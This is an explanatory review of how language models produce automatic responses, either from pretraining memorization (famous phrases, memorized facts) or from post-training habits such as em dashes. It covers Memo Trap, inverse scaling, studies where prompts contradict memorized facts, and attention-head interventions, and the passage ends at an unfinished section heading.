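# Automatic responses in language models: pretraining memorization and post-training habits

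## Two training stages that can each produce an automatic answer

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually from among the most probable. Often a single continuation has nearly all the probability. The model can then produce that continuation even when the prompt requires a different one, and the result looks automatic, like a person's slip of the tongue.

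Suppose a user asks a chatbot to finish "A stitch in time saves" with any word except the usual one, and it writes "nine". (A test called Memo Trap consists of requests like this.) Another user asks for an email without em dashes and gets one that has them. In both cases the chatbot fails to follow a plain instruction, but the causes may be different. The proverb appears in the same words in a great deal of human writing, so a model could learn its ending long before it is trained to be a chatbot. Em dashes are common in human writing too, but hardly any sentence needs one, and heavy use of them might come from the later training in which developers teach a model how an assistant should write. If the causes differ, the prompts that help may also differ.

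### Prepotent responses in people and in models

Psychologists call the response that wins in such cases a prepotent response. Practice has made it strong enough to be the default, and a system must override it when the task calls for another. The standard demonstration is the Stroop task. Khng and Lee (2014), in *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, describe the classic version, in which people see the word RED printed in blue and have to name the ink colour. They take longer than they would with a plain patch of colour, and they sometimes answer "red". The usual explanation is that people have had far more practice reading words than naming ink colours. *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions* defines response inhibition as the ability to deliberately control or inhibit prepotent responses.

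*Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a well-known neural-network model of the task that illustrates the practice explanation. The network has one pathway for reading words and one for naming colours, and the reading pathway has stronger connections. A separate layer of units represents the current task and sends extra activity into the matching pathway. Without this extra activity, the reading pathway determines the network's response.

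The Hayling test comes closer to the proverb. People first complete sentences with the expected word, then complete other sentences with an unconnected one. *Executive function abilities in cognitively healthy young and older adults* gives the example "The captain wanted to stay with the sinking...". Loconte, Orrù and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools*, gave an Italian version to four chat models from 2022 and 2023. GPT-3.5 gave sensible endings instead of unrelated ones so often that it fell below the fifth percentile of healthy people. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 made no more of these errors than people normally do. So three of the four could already suppress an obvious ending in 2023, at least on this test and with one worked example in the prompt.

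Other versions of the problem have lasted longer. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on a text version of the Stroop task, in which a written label gives the colour instead of the ink. The models were right 93% of the time when the word and label agreed, but only 56% when they conflicted. People dropped only from 98% to 93%. On conflicting items, the models answered with the word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Nearly all of these models answered without reasoning first, and many were small, so the figures don't show how the strongest systems of late 2026 would perform.

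Calling a model's response prepotent describes its behaviour and leaves open whether the model wants anything. The term doesn't imply wanting in people either, since someone who blurts out "red" was trying to say "blue", and the slip is evidence of practice. Nor does it specify a mechanism. Khng and Lee note that some psychologists explain the Stroop effect without inhibition, for instance by how firmly a person keeps the goal active. Borrowing any such term from psychology calls for caution because, as Hou and colleagues point out, a model can show an effect in the same direction as people while making quite different errors.

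### What each training stage rewards

One advantage of studying prepotent responses in language models is that the developer chose the training data and, in principle, still has it. *Clarifying the Role of Negative Emotions in the Origin and Control* notes that only a few studies of people have looked systematically at how prepotency develops.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model is trained on a huge body of text to predict each next token. Training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the text, where xₜ is the token that actually came next. This rewards only accurate prediction, and after "A stitch in time saves" the accurate prediction is "nine". The model at the end of this stage is called a base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the process for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained on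 up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge (midtraining), and finished with a shorter run on long documents.

Base models continue text and do not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009, in text that resembles a fragment of a web page. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, gives only Bush's name and his dates in office.

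Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts with target answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, so SFT trains the model to reproduce the exact wording of the targets, including any habits of the people or models that wrote them, such as frequent use of em dashes.

Preference optimization comes next in most recipes, and it has no target wording. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. First, people judge a model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that predicts those judgements. Finally, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its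 outputs score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model (the KL penalty, whose weight is β). RLHF therefore rewards whatever the reward model has learned to associate with the raters' approval, over the whole response, and that can include features nobody set out to encourage. Lambert lists a bias toward length among the known side effects. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

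The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces human judgement with a program that verifies the answer, for example by checking a sum or running code against its tests. Style isn't rewarded unless the program happens to measure it, but a habit that tends to accompany correct answers could still become more common.

Post-training has usually been the smaller part of training. Lambert estimates that it took about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model of early 2025, and adds that the share at leading developers has been growing fast. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the pretraining stages and 9 for post-training. These figures are a poor guide to how strong a particular habit will be, because post-training concentrates on one narrow kind of text, an assistant's reply, while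 pretraining covers many kinds.

### Stored passages and frequent patterns

Pretraining can make a response automatic in two ways. One is verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word given its beginning. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* by giving a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and having it generate the next 32, choosing the most probable token at each step. The memorization score is the share of generated tokens that match the original at the same position, and a sequence counts as memorized only if all 32 match.

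The strictness matters because a model can score well without having memorized the text. In one of the paper's made-up examples, the true text is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States" and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom". That output scores 0.7, although knowledge of ordinary English would be enough to produce it. Most proverbs are too short for a test with 64 tokens, but the underlying definition allows a prompt of any length k. A string counts as memorized if it exists in the training data and the model generates it when given the k tokens before it.

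A high-frequency pattern is a form or association common in the training text, such as "doctor" with "hospital", which a model favours without having stored one particular passage. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measured the pull of such associations with prompts that define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The score is the log-probability of "forest" minus that of "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weak associations, such as "class". In one small model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the score was about 16.8 with "class" and 8.0 with "doctor". "Forest" was still much more likely than "hospital" in both cases, so a test that only marked answers right or wrong would have missed the interference. Wang found interference on average in each of the 11 settings tested, which covered base and instruction-tuned models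 from four families.

A model may complete "a stitch in time saves" with "nine" both because it has stored the proverb and because rhythm and looser word associations make "nine" likely. The two causes are easier to separate in extreme cases, such as a long passage recited from a novel or the association between "doctor" and "hospital".

The number of repetitions needed to memorize a passage depends on the model. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, review evidence that memorization rises with the number of copies of a passage in the training data and with the size of the model. Larger models also need fewer repetitions. To rule out help from the regularities of language, they trained transformers (the usual architecture of language models) on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits, some of which appeared far more often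 than others. With practice, the models memorized new sequences faster, and the largest one-layer model learned some of them from a single presentation. The threshold for memorization was 90% average accuracy, which is looser than word-for-word reproduction, and random digits are very different from proverbs. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that only very famous text gets memorized word for word.

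### Finding where a response came from

The easiest way to tell which stage produced a response is to give the same task to a base model and its tuned version. A response that is already strong in the base model did not begin in that model's post-training. Wang's interference meets this condition because it appears in base models, and in the statistical analysis instruction tuning is associated with somewhat less of it. The comparison is rarely exact, however, because base models often need a different prompt to produce an answer at all. Both stages can also contribute to the same response, which might occur once in a hundred tries before post-training and ninety times after it. In that case, pretraining supplied the response and post-training made it prepotent, so a report that names only one source will mislead.

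Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, can show more precisely when a habit appeared. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the release of thousands of checkpoints along with the full training data, and Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoints and data for every stage of Olmo 3. If a habit is rare after SFT and common after DPO, it became common during DPO. DPO alone might not have produced it, though, because DPO started from the model that SFT produced. Olmo 3 also includes versions trained with RLVR directly from the base model, so researchers can study RLVR without the intermediate stages.

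Where the training data are open, researchers can search them for the text behind a response. Finding it shows that the model could have learned the response from that text, but not that it did. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that attribution to data confuses what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again with how each example affected this particular run, given the order of the examples. The answers can differ because later data have more influence on behaviour, which by itself would favour post-training as the source of a response. Memorized passages may be an exception. In their 2023 study of memorization, Biderman and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that a sequence's position in the pretraining data did not affect whether a model memorized it.

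The most direct but most expensive test is to remove the suspect data and train again. Ettinger and colleagues put one complete run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at about $2.75 million, so researchers mostly do this with small models or repeat only the last stages. A cheaper substitute is to continue training an existing model on altered data. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports such an experiment on GPT-2, using verbs that allow two word orders ("give the book to her", "give her the book"). Tripling the frequency of the conventional order strengthened the model's avoidance of the other order by 0.73 on the study's scale. Tripling the frequency of the unconventional order weakened that avoidance by only 0.29, and it barely changed in a control condition. The experiment shows that frequency can cause a preference, but not how a model would behave if it had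 never seen one of the orders, because GPT-2 had already learned both.

All of these methods assume that pretraining text and post-training text are different, but in recent models they overlap. Some of the overlap is deliberate, as in Olmo 3, whose midtraining data include instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Some comes from web crawls. *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that any large crawl must now be presumed to contain an unknown amount of model-written text. A base model trained in 2026 was probably trained on many answers by earlier assistants, including their em dashes. If it overuses em dashes, the habit came directly from its own pretraining and indirectly from the post-training of another company's chatbot.

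This overlap has already misled researchers in a neighbouring field. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning with spurious rewards improved a model's scores as much as correct rewards did. One explanation they give is that the midtraining data contained the test questions. If so, anyone who looked only at the final stage would have overestimated its effect. Older base models, from before chatbots were common, are less affected by this overlap, but they are also smaller and weaker than the models people now use.

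### Three hypotheses

The separate-kinds hypothesis is that responses from pretraining and responses from post-training differ in nature, and that different prompts are needed to override them. It predicts a crossover. For example, demonstrations, meaning worked examples of the wanted behaviour placed in the prompt, might stop a model from giving a memorized ending but have little effect on a punctuation habit, while some other kind of prompt did the reverse. There is a loose parallel in psychology. Khng and Lee compared the Stroop task with the stop-signal task, in which people press a key for each item but must hold back when they hear a beep. Reaction-time measures from the two tasks were mostly uncorrelated in 178 adolescents. One possible explanation they discuss is that the Stroop task requires people to override a long-entrenched process, and the stop-signal task a recently learned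 one. They also acknowledge that poor measurement could produce the same result, so the parallel suggests the hypothesis but gives it little support.

The sharpening hypothesis holds that post-training creates no new automatic responses and only makes a model favor some of those it learned in pretraining. It comes from two broader ideas that Lambert discusses. His own elicitation theory is that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has. The superficial alignment hypothesis, from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, makes the stronger claim that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use. Lambert rejects this stronger claim because reinforcement learning on mathematics can teach a base model long chains of reasoning that raise its scores on other tests. He expects even the elicitation theory to hold only where post-training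 is light. But both ideas are mainly about abilities, and overusing a word or punctuation mark requires no new ability, so the sharpening hypothesis could be true of habits and false of reasoning. It can be tested by looking for each habit in the base model's output. The hypothesis is only interesting if it requires more than occasional occurrences, because almost any word or punctuation mark will appear there occasionally.

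According to the strength hypothesis, the task and the amount of practice matter more than the training stage the practice came from. Wang found that, in three of the four kinds of redefinition tested, the familiar word interfered more when the model favoured it more strongly without a redefinition. There was no clear relation in the fourth kind, where the prompt gave a word the meaning of its opposite. The form of the request also matters. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines models told to avoid a particular word. In just over a quarter of the failures, naming the word had made it more probable, and in another 40% the instruction had lowered its probability, but not enough.

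The two examples at the start differ in these respects. The proverb needs one override, at a known place, while a ban on em dashes needs one at every point in the email where an em dash might go, and the request has to mention the thing it forbids. If the em dash were harder to override, we couldn't conclude anything about post-training from that alone. A fair comparison would apply the same kind of request to two responses of about equal initial strength, one from each stage.

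## Famous phrases that the prompt asks to end differently

Memo Trap, the source of the proverb example in the previous section, measures how strongly a model favours the usual ending of a famous phrase when the prompt asks for a different one. Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu submitted it to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning tasks and the results.

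### One item and its score

The paper's sample item is 'Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow', with the options "heavy." and "fonder." The correct option is "heavy."

The model doesn't have to write anything. The scorer reads off the probability that the model gives each option as the next piece of text, then rescales the two so that they add up to 1:

p = P(heavy | prompt) / (P(heavy | prompt) + P(fonder | prompt))

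The item counts as correct if p is above one half, so random guessing gives 50%. An accuracy of 31% means that the requested ending was more likely than the famous one on 31% of items. The model wouldn't necessarily write the famous ending on the other 69%, because a third continuation could be more likely than either.

There are 936 items, and the people who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time. According to the organisers' announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, one subtask includes racist Jim Crow laws and homophobic Bible verses, so a model that recites the original there does harm as well as disobeying the prompt.

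McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the design, since a model might prefer the usual word as the start of a longer ending. "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy" would satisfy the instruction, but a preference for "fonder" counts as an error. They suggest adding a full stop to each option to rule this out. The sample item already has full stops, so the flaw may affect only part of the data.

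### Accuracy falls as models grow

Inverse scaling means that a model gets worse at a task as it gets better at its training objective, which here is predicting text. McKenzie and colleagues found that accuracy on Memo Trap fell steadily with training compute in most of the model families they tested. The exceptions were Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM, where accuracy rose slightly at the largest sizes, but even there the smallest model scored above chance and the largest below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model.

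Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* that PaLM's accuracy was 54.6% with 1 billion parameters, 33.5% with 8 billion, 31.0% with 62 billion and 40.2% with 540 billion.

The task's creators think that larger models memorize common texts more deeply, and that this outweighs their being generally better at following instructions. The first part of this explanation fits the evidence in the previous section. McKenzie and colleagues cite an estimate that a model ten times as large memorized about 19% more of its training text.

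Size alone is still weak evidence about where the failure came from, because large and small models can differ in other ways. For example, the 1-billion-parameter PaLM was trained on 40 billion tokens and the larger versions on 780 billion, so the steepest drop in the series coincides with almost twenty times as much training text. The smallest model's 54.6% also doesn't show that it understood the request, because that score is close to chance and even a slight tendency to repeat words from the prompt would favour "heavy".

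### Accuracy falls during pretraining

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, removed most of these differences by testing the same models at several points in their training. They used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight learned from the same 300-billion-token collection of text, and the developers released checkpoints along the way. Michaelov and Bergen ran Memo Trap on each model at eight checkpoints, from 4 billion tokens to the end of training, which gave 64 measurements. They then fitted a regression of this form, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens so far, and all variables are standardized:

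accuracy = a·log N + b·log D + c·(log N × log D)

All three coefficients were negative, with t-values (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −10.05 for model size, −11.34 for training tokens and −9.71 for their interaction. So accuracy fell as models grew and as training went on, and it fell faster during training in the larger models.

This links the failure to pretraining much more strongly than a comparison of model sizes does. Two checkpoints of one Pythia model have the same architecture and number of parameters, and differ only in how much they have been trained on next-token prediction. Neither had any post-training, so post-training can't have caused the decline.

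The 64 measurements come from only eight training runs, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the t-values probably overstate the certainty. The decline also isn't a general effect of long pretraining on tasks of this sort. In Resisting Correction, another Prize task, a model has to repeat a sentence without fixing the mistake in it. McKenzie and colleagues attribute failures on both tasks to a strong prior from pretraining, yet the Pythia models mostly improved on Resisting Correction with size and training, and only the largest showed a late decline.

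McKenzie and colleagues did a similar test with base models from Anthropic, using 15 checkpoints of each model, up to 400 billion training tokens. On Memo Trap, the smaller models tended to improve during training, while the large models' accuracy rose and then fell. One plausible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that a model first learns to use the word named in the prompt, and a large model later learns the phrase so well that it gives the usual ending anyway.

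*Inverse Scaling* and *Emergent Inabilities?* report results only for the task as a whole, so they don't show whether models fail most on the phrases they have memorized best. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) did find a similar link between memorization and failure on altered riddles.

### Base models and tuned models

Most of these results come from base models (GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM, Pythia and Anthropic's plain language models). A base model continues text, so it processes "Write a quote that ends in the word..." as the start of a document rather than as an instruction. The low scores therefore show how strongly the famous phrase determines the continuation, but they don't show that a model trained to follow instructions would ignore the instruction.

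The contest also covered tuned models. OpenAI had trained its FeedME series on model-written samples that human raters liked. Anthropic supplied one series trained with RLHF and another trained to imitate a base model prompted to act as a helpful chatbot. All of them showed much the same trend on Memo Trap as the base models, and an early RLHF version of GPT-4 also scored below chance. The instruction-following training that developers used in 2022 evidently did not remove the problem. The comparison is rough because the organisers gave Anthropic's tuned models plain text instead of the dialogue format they were trained on. Tuning could even worsen inverse scaling on a related task, Resisting Correction, where the trend was stronger in the FeedME and RLHF models.

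In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (October 2026), Lou, Hu and colleagues found that the problem persists in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small tuned model from 2024. They let the model write responses to Memo Trap prompts and searched the first 256 tokens for each ending. The model gave only the memorized ending on about 67% of items and only the requested one on about 30%. These figures aren't comparable with the contest's accuracies, because the contest compared probabilities instead of generating text, and because this test used phrases that the model always completed with the usual ending when nothing in the prompt conflicted with it.

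Lou and colleagues then changed the model's behaviour without changing the prompt. They collected factual questions in two versions, one alone and one after a passage that contradicts the true answer. At one layer, they averaged the model's internal activations for each version and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction v. While the model processes a new prompt, they add αv to its activations. A positive α pushes the model toward what it learned in training, and a negative α pushes it toward what the prompt contains.

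A direction learned only from factual questions raised the share of requested endings on Memo Trap from 30.0% to 53.3%. The model must therefore have had the requested word available in many of the cases where it wrote the famous one. The result suggests that memorized phrases and memorized facts compete with the prompt in partly the same way. However, much of the gain may come simply from making the model rely more on whatever is in the prompt. In a control experiment, a direction derived from irrelevant passages raised the share from 29.7% to 47.5%, while one derived from contradictory passages raised it to 57.0%.

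### What one demonstration does

Wei and colleagues tested whether inverse scaling would continue in a bigger model. The largest PaLM used about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. With it included, only four of the eleven Prize tasks still showed inverse scaling. Another task improved steadily with size, and the remaining six were U-shaped, meaning that accuracy fell up to a certain size and then rose.

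They count Memo Trap among the U-shaped tasks because accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.2% at the last increase in model size. That label is generous, since the largest model is still below chance and well below the 54.6% of the smallest. To explain the U shape, they propose that each task contains an easier "distractor task", in this case reciting the quotation. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones can do the distractor, and the largest begin to do the real one. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

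Wei and colleagues also tried putting a demonstration before each item. With one demonstration drawn at random from the dataset, the four tasks that had shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat, leaving none of the eleven tasks with inverse scaling. But when they used the same hand-written demonstration throughout, one of the four, a task about breaking a repetitive pattern, went back to inverse scaling, with accuracy under 3% at every model size.

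On Memo Trap itself, demonstrations helped every PaLM model except the smallest, where they made almost no difference.

| Prompt given to PaLM | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| One random demonstration | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
| One fixed demonstration | 55.1% | 53.1% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| Fixed demonstration with worked reasoning | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |

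In the last row, the model had to write out its reasoning and then give an answer that exactly matched the correct one, so the 50% chance level of the other rows doesn't apply. The small model probably scored 4.5% because it couldn't produce this kind of reasoning. The three larger models did far better than with the plain demonstration, even though the scoring was stricter.

Demonstrations did not always remove the effect of model size. McKenzie and colleagues gave 1 to 72 demonstrations to Anthropic's base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy on Memo Trap improved at every size, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones.

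The demonstration may have helped PaLM by giving it a pattern to copy rather than by making the instruction clearer, since PaLM is a base model with no training in following instructions. In every Memo Trap item of the kind shown above, the prompt already contains the correct ending in quotation marks. A single solved item shows that the text finishes with the quoted word, and a model can continue that pattern without treating the opening sentence as a command. A request for a random number contains no such word to copy.

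Two further experiments, which neither Wei and colleagues nor McKenzie and colleagues report, could separate these explanations. The first would delete the instruction from the demonstration but keep the quoted word and the matching ending. If accuracy rose just as much, copying would be enough to explain the gain. The second would keep the instruction but show the famous ending after it. If the model then went back to famous endings, it would be following the example over the instruction. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 44.1% with the random demonstration and 69.7% with the fixed one, so the details of the example matter. This fits copying somewhat better, but the fixed demonstration was written by hand and may simply have been easier to understand.

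The uncertainty also affects how to interpret GPT-4's success on the Hayling test, because its prompt included a worked example there but not on Memo Trap, where it scored below chance.

### Reasoning before the answer

Worked reasoning helped PaLM so much that models trained to reason at length should do well on Memo Trap. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested three such models on it, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and varied how long each one reasoned. For the OpenAI models they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. For Claude they wrote a token budget into the prompt, along with phrases such as "think harder".

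Accuracy rose with longer reasoning in o3 and o4-mini. In Claude Sonnet 4, it dropped when extended reasoning was switched on, then held steady as the reasoning got longer. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the OpenAI models have no setting that turns reasoning off, so nobody knows whether they would have shown the same initial drop. The two Claude conditions also differed in more than reasoning, since the prompt for the condition without it told the model to answer directly without thinking.

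The same Claude model showed the opposite result on a similar task. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026) took 100 common Italian proverbs and wrote four false endings for each: one that sounds like the original, a literal synonym, an opposite and a trivial one. Their English example of a synonym ending is "Actions speak... at higher volume compared to speech". In the prompt, they ask the model for the option that completes the proverb exactly, and the right answer is always the fifth, "None of the other answers".

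Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73% with reasoning and 46% without. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 74%, while DeepSeek V3, its counterpart without reasoning, scored 40%. The highest score was o3's 86%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored only 6%. Maverick completed 88% of the proverbs correctly when simply asked to finish them, so lack of knowledge explains little of the difference.

The difference between the two tasks may explain why reasoning helped Claude on the Italian task but not on Memo Trap. Memo Trap states the required word, so there is little to work out. The Italian task requires a model to recall the original ending and compare it with each option, which it can do in written reasoning. This doesn't explain why longer reasoning helped o3 on Memo Trap. The models tested are also now well behind the best available.

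The Italian task may also not measure the same kind of failure. A model can't recite the memorized ending because it isn't among the options. In the four best models, between 86% and 92% of the errors came from choosing the synonym. Mensa and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorized patterns than on an understanding of the proverbs. If anything, the synonym errors suggest the opposite, because a model that relied only on the stored wording would have rejected the synonym. These models seem to have accepted an ending with the right meaning although the prompt required the exact words.

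The written reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 supports this interpretation. Both models kept mentioning the true ending, even on items they got wrong. On the Italian version of "All that glitters is not gold", which ends in "luccica" (glitters), R1 recalled the word, noted that none of the options contained it, and settled on the option with "lucida" as close enough. In 14 of Qwen 3's 113 wrong responses, the reasoning ended on the correct option, but the model then gave a different letter.

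## Memorized facts contradicted by the prompt

A model can learn that Warsaw is the capital of Poland from thousands of sentences that share little besides the two names, whereas a proverb keeps nearly the same wording each time. Contradicting such a fact in a prompt therefore shows what the prompt can override when the model has no passage to recite.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, wrote prompts that state a false capital for a country, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for that country's capital. In this example, they counted an answer containing "Warsaw" as memorized and one containing "London" as in-context. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals.

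Unlike the prompts in Memo Trap, these prompts don't specify which answer to give. The false sentence could be a correction, a hypothetical or a mistake, so neither answer is clearly wrong. The results show only whether models tend to use the prompt or the memorized fact.

### How often the model met the fact

Yu and colleagues used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appears in its 210 million documents. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its real capital even though the prompt contradicted it. Larger models gave more memorized answers overall, and the increase began with the countries mentioned most often and then spread to those mentioned less often.

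The models also adopted an obscure false capital, such as Palikir, more readily than a famous one, such as Beijing, even though the choice of false city is unrelated to how well a model knows the capital of Poland. A famous city may be so strongly tied to its own country that this tie competes with the new pairing, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models, using general word counts as a stand-in for training data that most developers keep private. Country frequency had a clear effect in 17 of them but none in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, two of the largest. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that general word counts may be a poor guide to Qwen's training data. It seems at least as likely that these two models favoured the memorized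 capital too rarely for frequency to make much difference. On a sample of 2,000 prompts in the original wording, Qwen3-14B did so 0.0% of the time and Qwen3-32B 2.1%.

Results from newer chat models fit this third explanation. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before questions such as who directed a film, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Four of the five models gave the false answer at least 94% of the time even for the best-known subjects. In a second test, each model answered the question first, and the false sentence came only in the next message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then switched to the false answer on 95% of obscure subjects but only 72% of well-known ones, and GPT-5.5 switched on 95% of obscure subjects and 71% of well-known ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

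Some of this gap probably reflects whether the model had memorized the fact at all. Without the false sentence, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and a model that never learned who directed an obscure film has no memorized answer to compete with the one in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that when asked who wrote a book, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters gave no correct answers even without a conflict.

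### Telling the model which source to use

Instructions can affect whether a model relies on the document or its memory much more than fame does. Jeripity Venkata took 100 of the questions and changed only the instruction that accompanied the false sentence. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. The second instruction also included a warning that the document might contain errors, so the models had a reason to distrust it as well as being told which source to use.

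Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that models followed instructions about which source to use much less reliably. They first asked each model about a question in several phrasings to find the answer it consistently accepted, then showed it a passage that agreed or disagreed with that answer. When told to use only the passage, every model did worse if the passage disagreed. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage that disagreed than with one that agreed. When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its answer, 33.7% if it argued plausibly for another answer, and 71.8% if it argued implausibly for one.

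The two studies' results probably differ because their tasks were different. A model can copy a director's name from a sentence about a film, but the passages in *Task Matters* often require some inference. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to copy out the sentence that answered the question, contradicting the models' memorized facts did little harm. The questions in *Task Matters* also each have more than one defensible answer, so a model's beliefs about them may be weaker than its belief about who directed a famous film.

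Stronger wording did not reliably help. The experiment tested three versions of the instruction, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use", on two small models. Mistral-7B's average score across all tasks rose from 45.7 with the weakest version to 49.5 with the strongest, while OLMo 2 7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8. Mistral's figures are less certain because, under the passage-only instruction, it did better in this experiment on passages that contradicted its memorized facts than on passages that agreed with them, the reverse of the main result.

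An instruction can even slightly reduce the behavior it is meant to produce. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly on its own. Adding one false sentence moved them to the false answer in 75.4% of cases. The researchers then told the models to answer only from context that applied to the question, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if applicable context was missing or contradictory. These rules required the false answer, but the models chose it less often, in 69.4% of cases.

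The instruction mainly made the models abstain more often. When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence, abstentions rose from 1.7% to 44.5%, as the rules required. But when the prompt contained only a true sentence, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. The instruction combined several demands, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered accuracy.

Prompt changes that aren't instructions can have a larger effect. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the question about the capital with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Qwen3-14B had never favoured the memorized capital after the question, but it favoured it 95% of the time after the unfinished sentence. This may be because "of course" tends to introduce widely known facts in ordinary text. Stating the false capital twice instead of once had the opposite effect, bringing every Pythia model to between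 85% and 97% in-context answers. Because results vary this much with the form of the prompt, it is risky to describe any model as generally favouring either memorized facts or the prompt.

### Strengthening and weakening attention heads

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, components that gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the model's internal state at the current token. Because the next-token scores depend on the sum of these additions, Yu and colleagues could calculate how much each of the 384 heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model raised the score of the memorized capital relative to the false one. They used the term "memory heads" for heads that consistently favoured the real capital and "in-context heads" for those that favoured the capital given in the prompt.

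They then multiplied the output of one head by a number α while the model ran. An α of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's contribution and a negative value reverses it. Setting α to −0.7 for a single memory head raised in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% across all prompts and reduced memorized answers from 43% to 4%. The effect of country frequency also disappeared.

Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising memorized answers only from 43% to 50%. Strengthening an in-context head raised in-context answers by 12 points, but helped little when the false city was famous. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention may be the wrong place to strengthen a memory, since earlier work found facts mainly in the feedforward parts of each layer, which process each token separately.

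The memory head also did not control memorized answers in general. On a collection of facts about many subjects, such as which company makes a product, the same change reduced both memorized and in-context answers, and the model gave more answers that were neither. Yu and colleagues found that the words the head promotes are mostly geographical. It seems to supply place names, and reversing it removes one of the two candidate answers without determining how the model chooses between them. Later work by Gaotang Li and colleagues, which Fouilhé and colleagues summarize, found that memory heads and context heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

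### One direction that sets the choice

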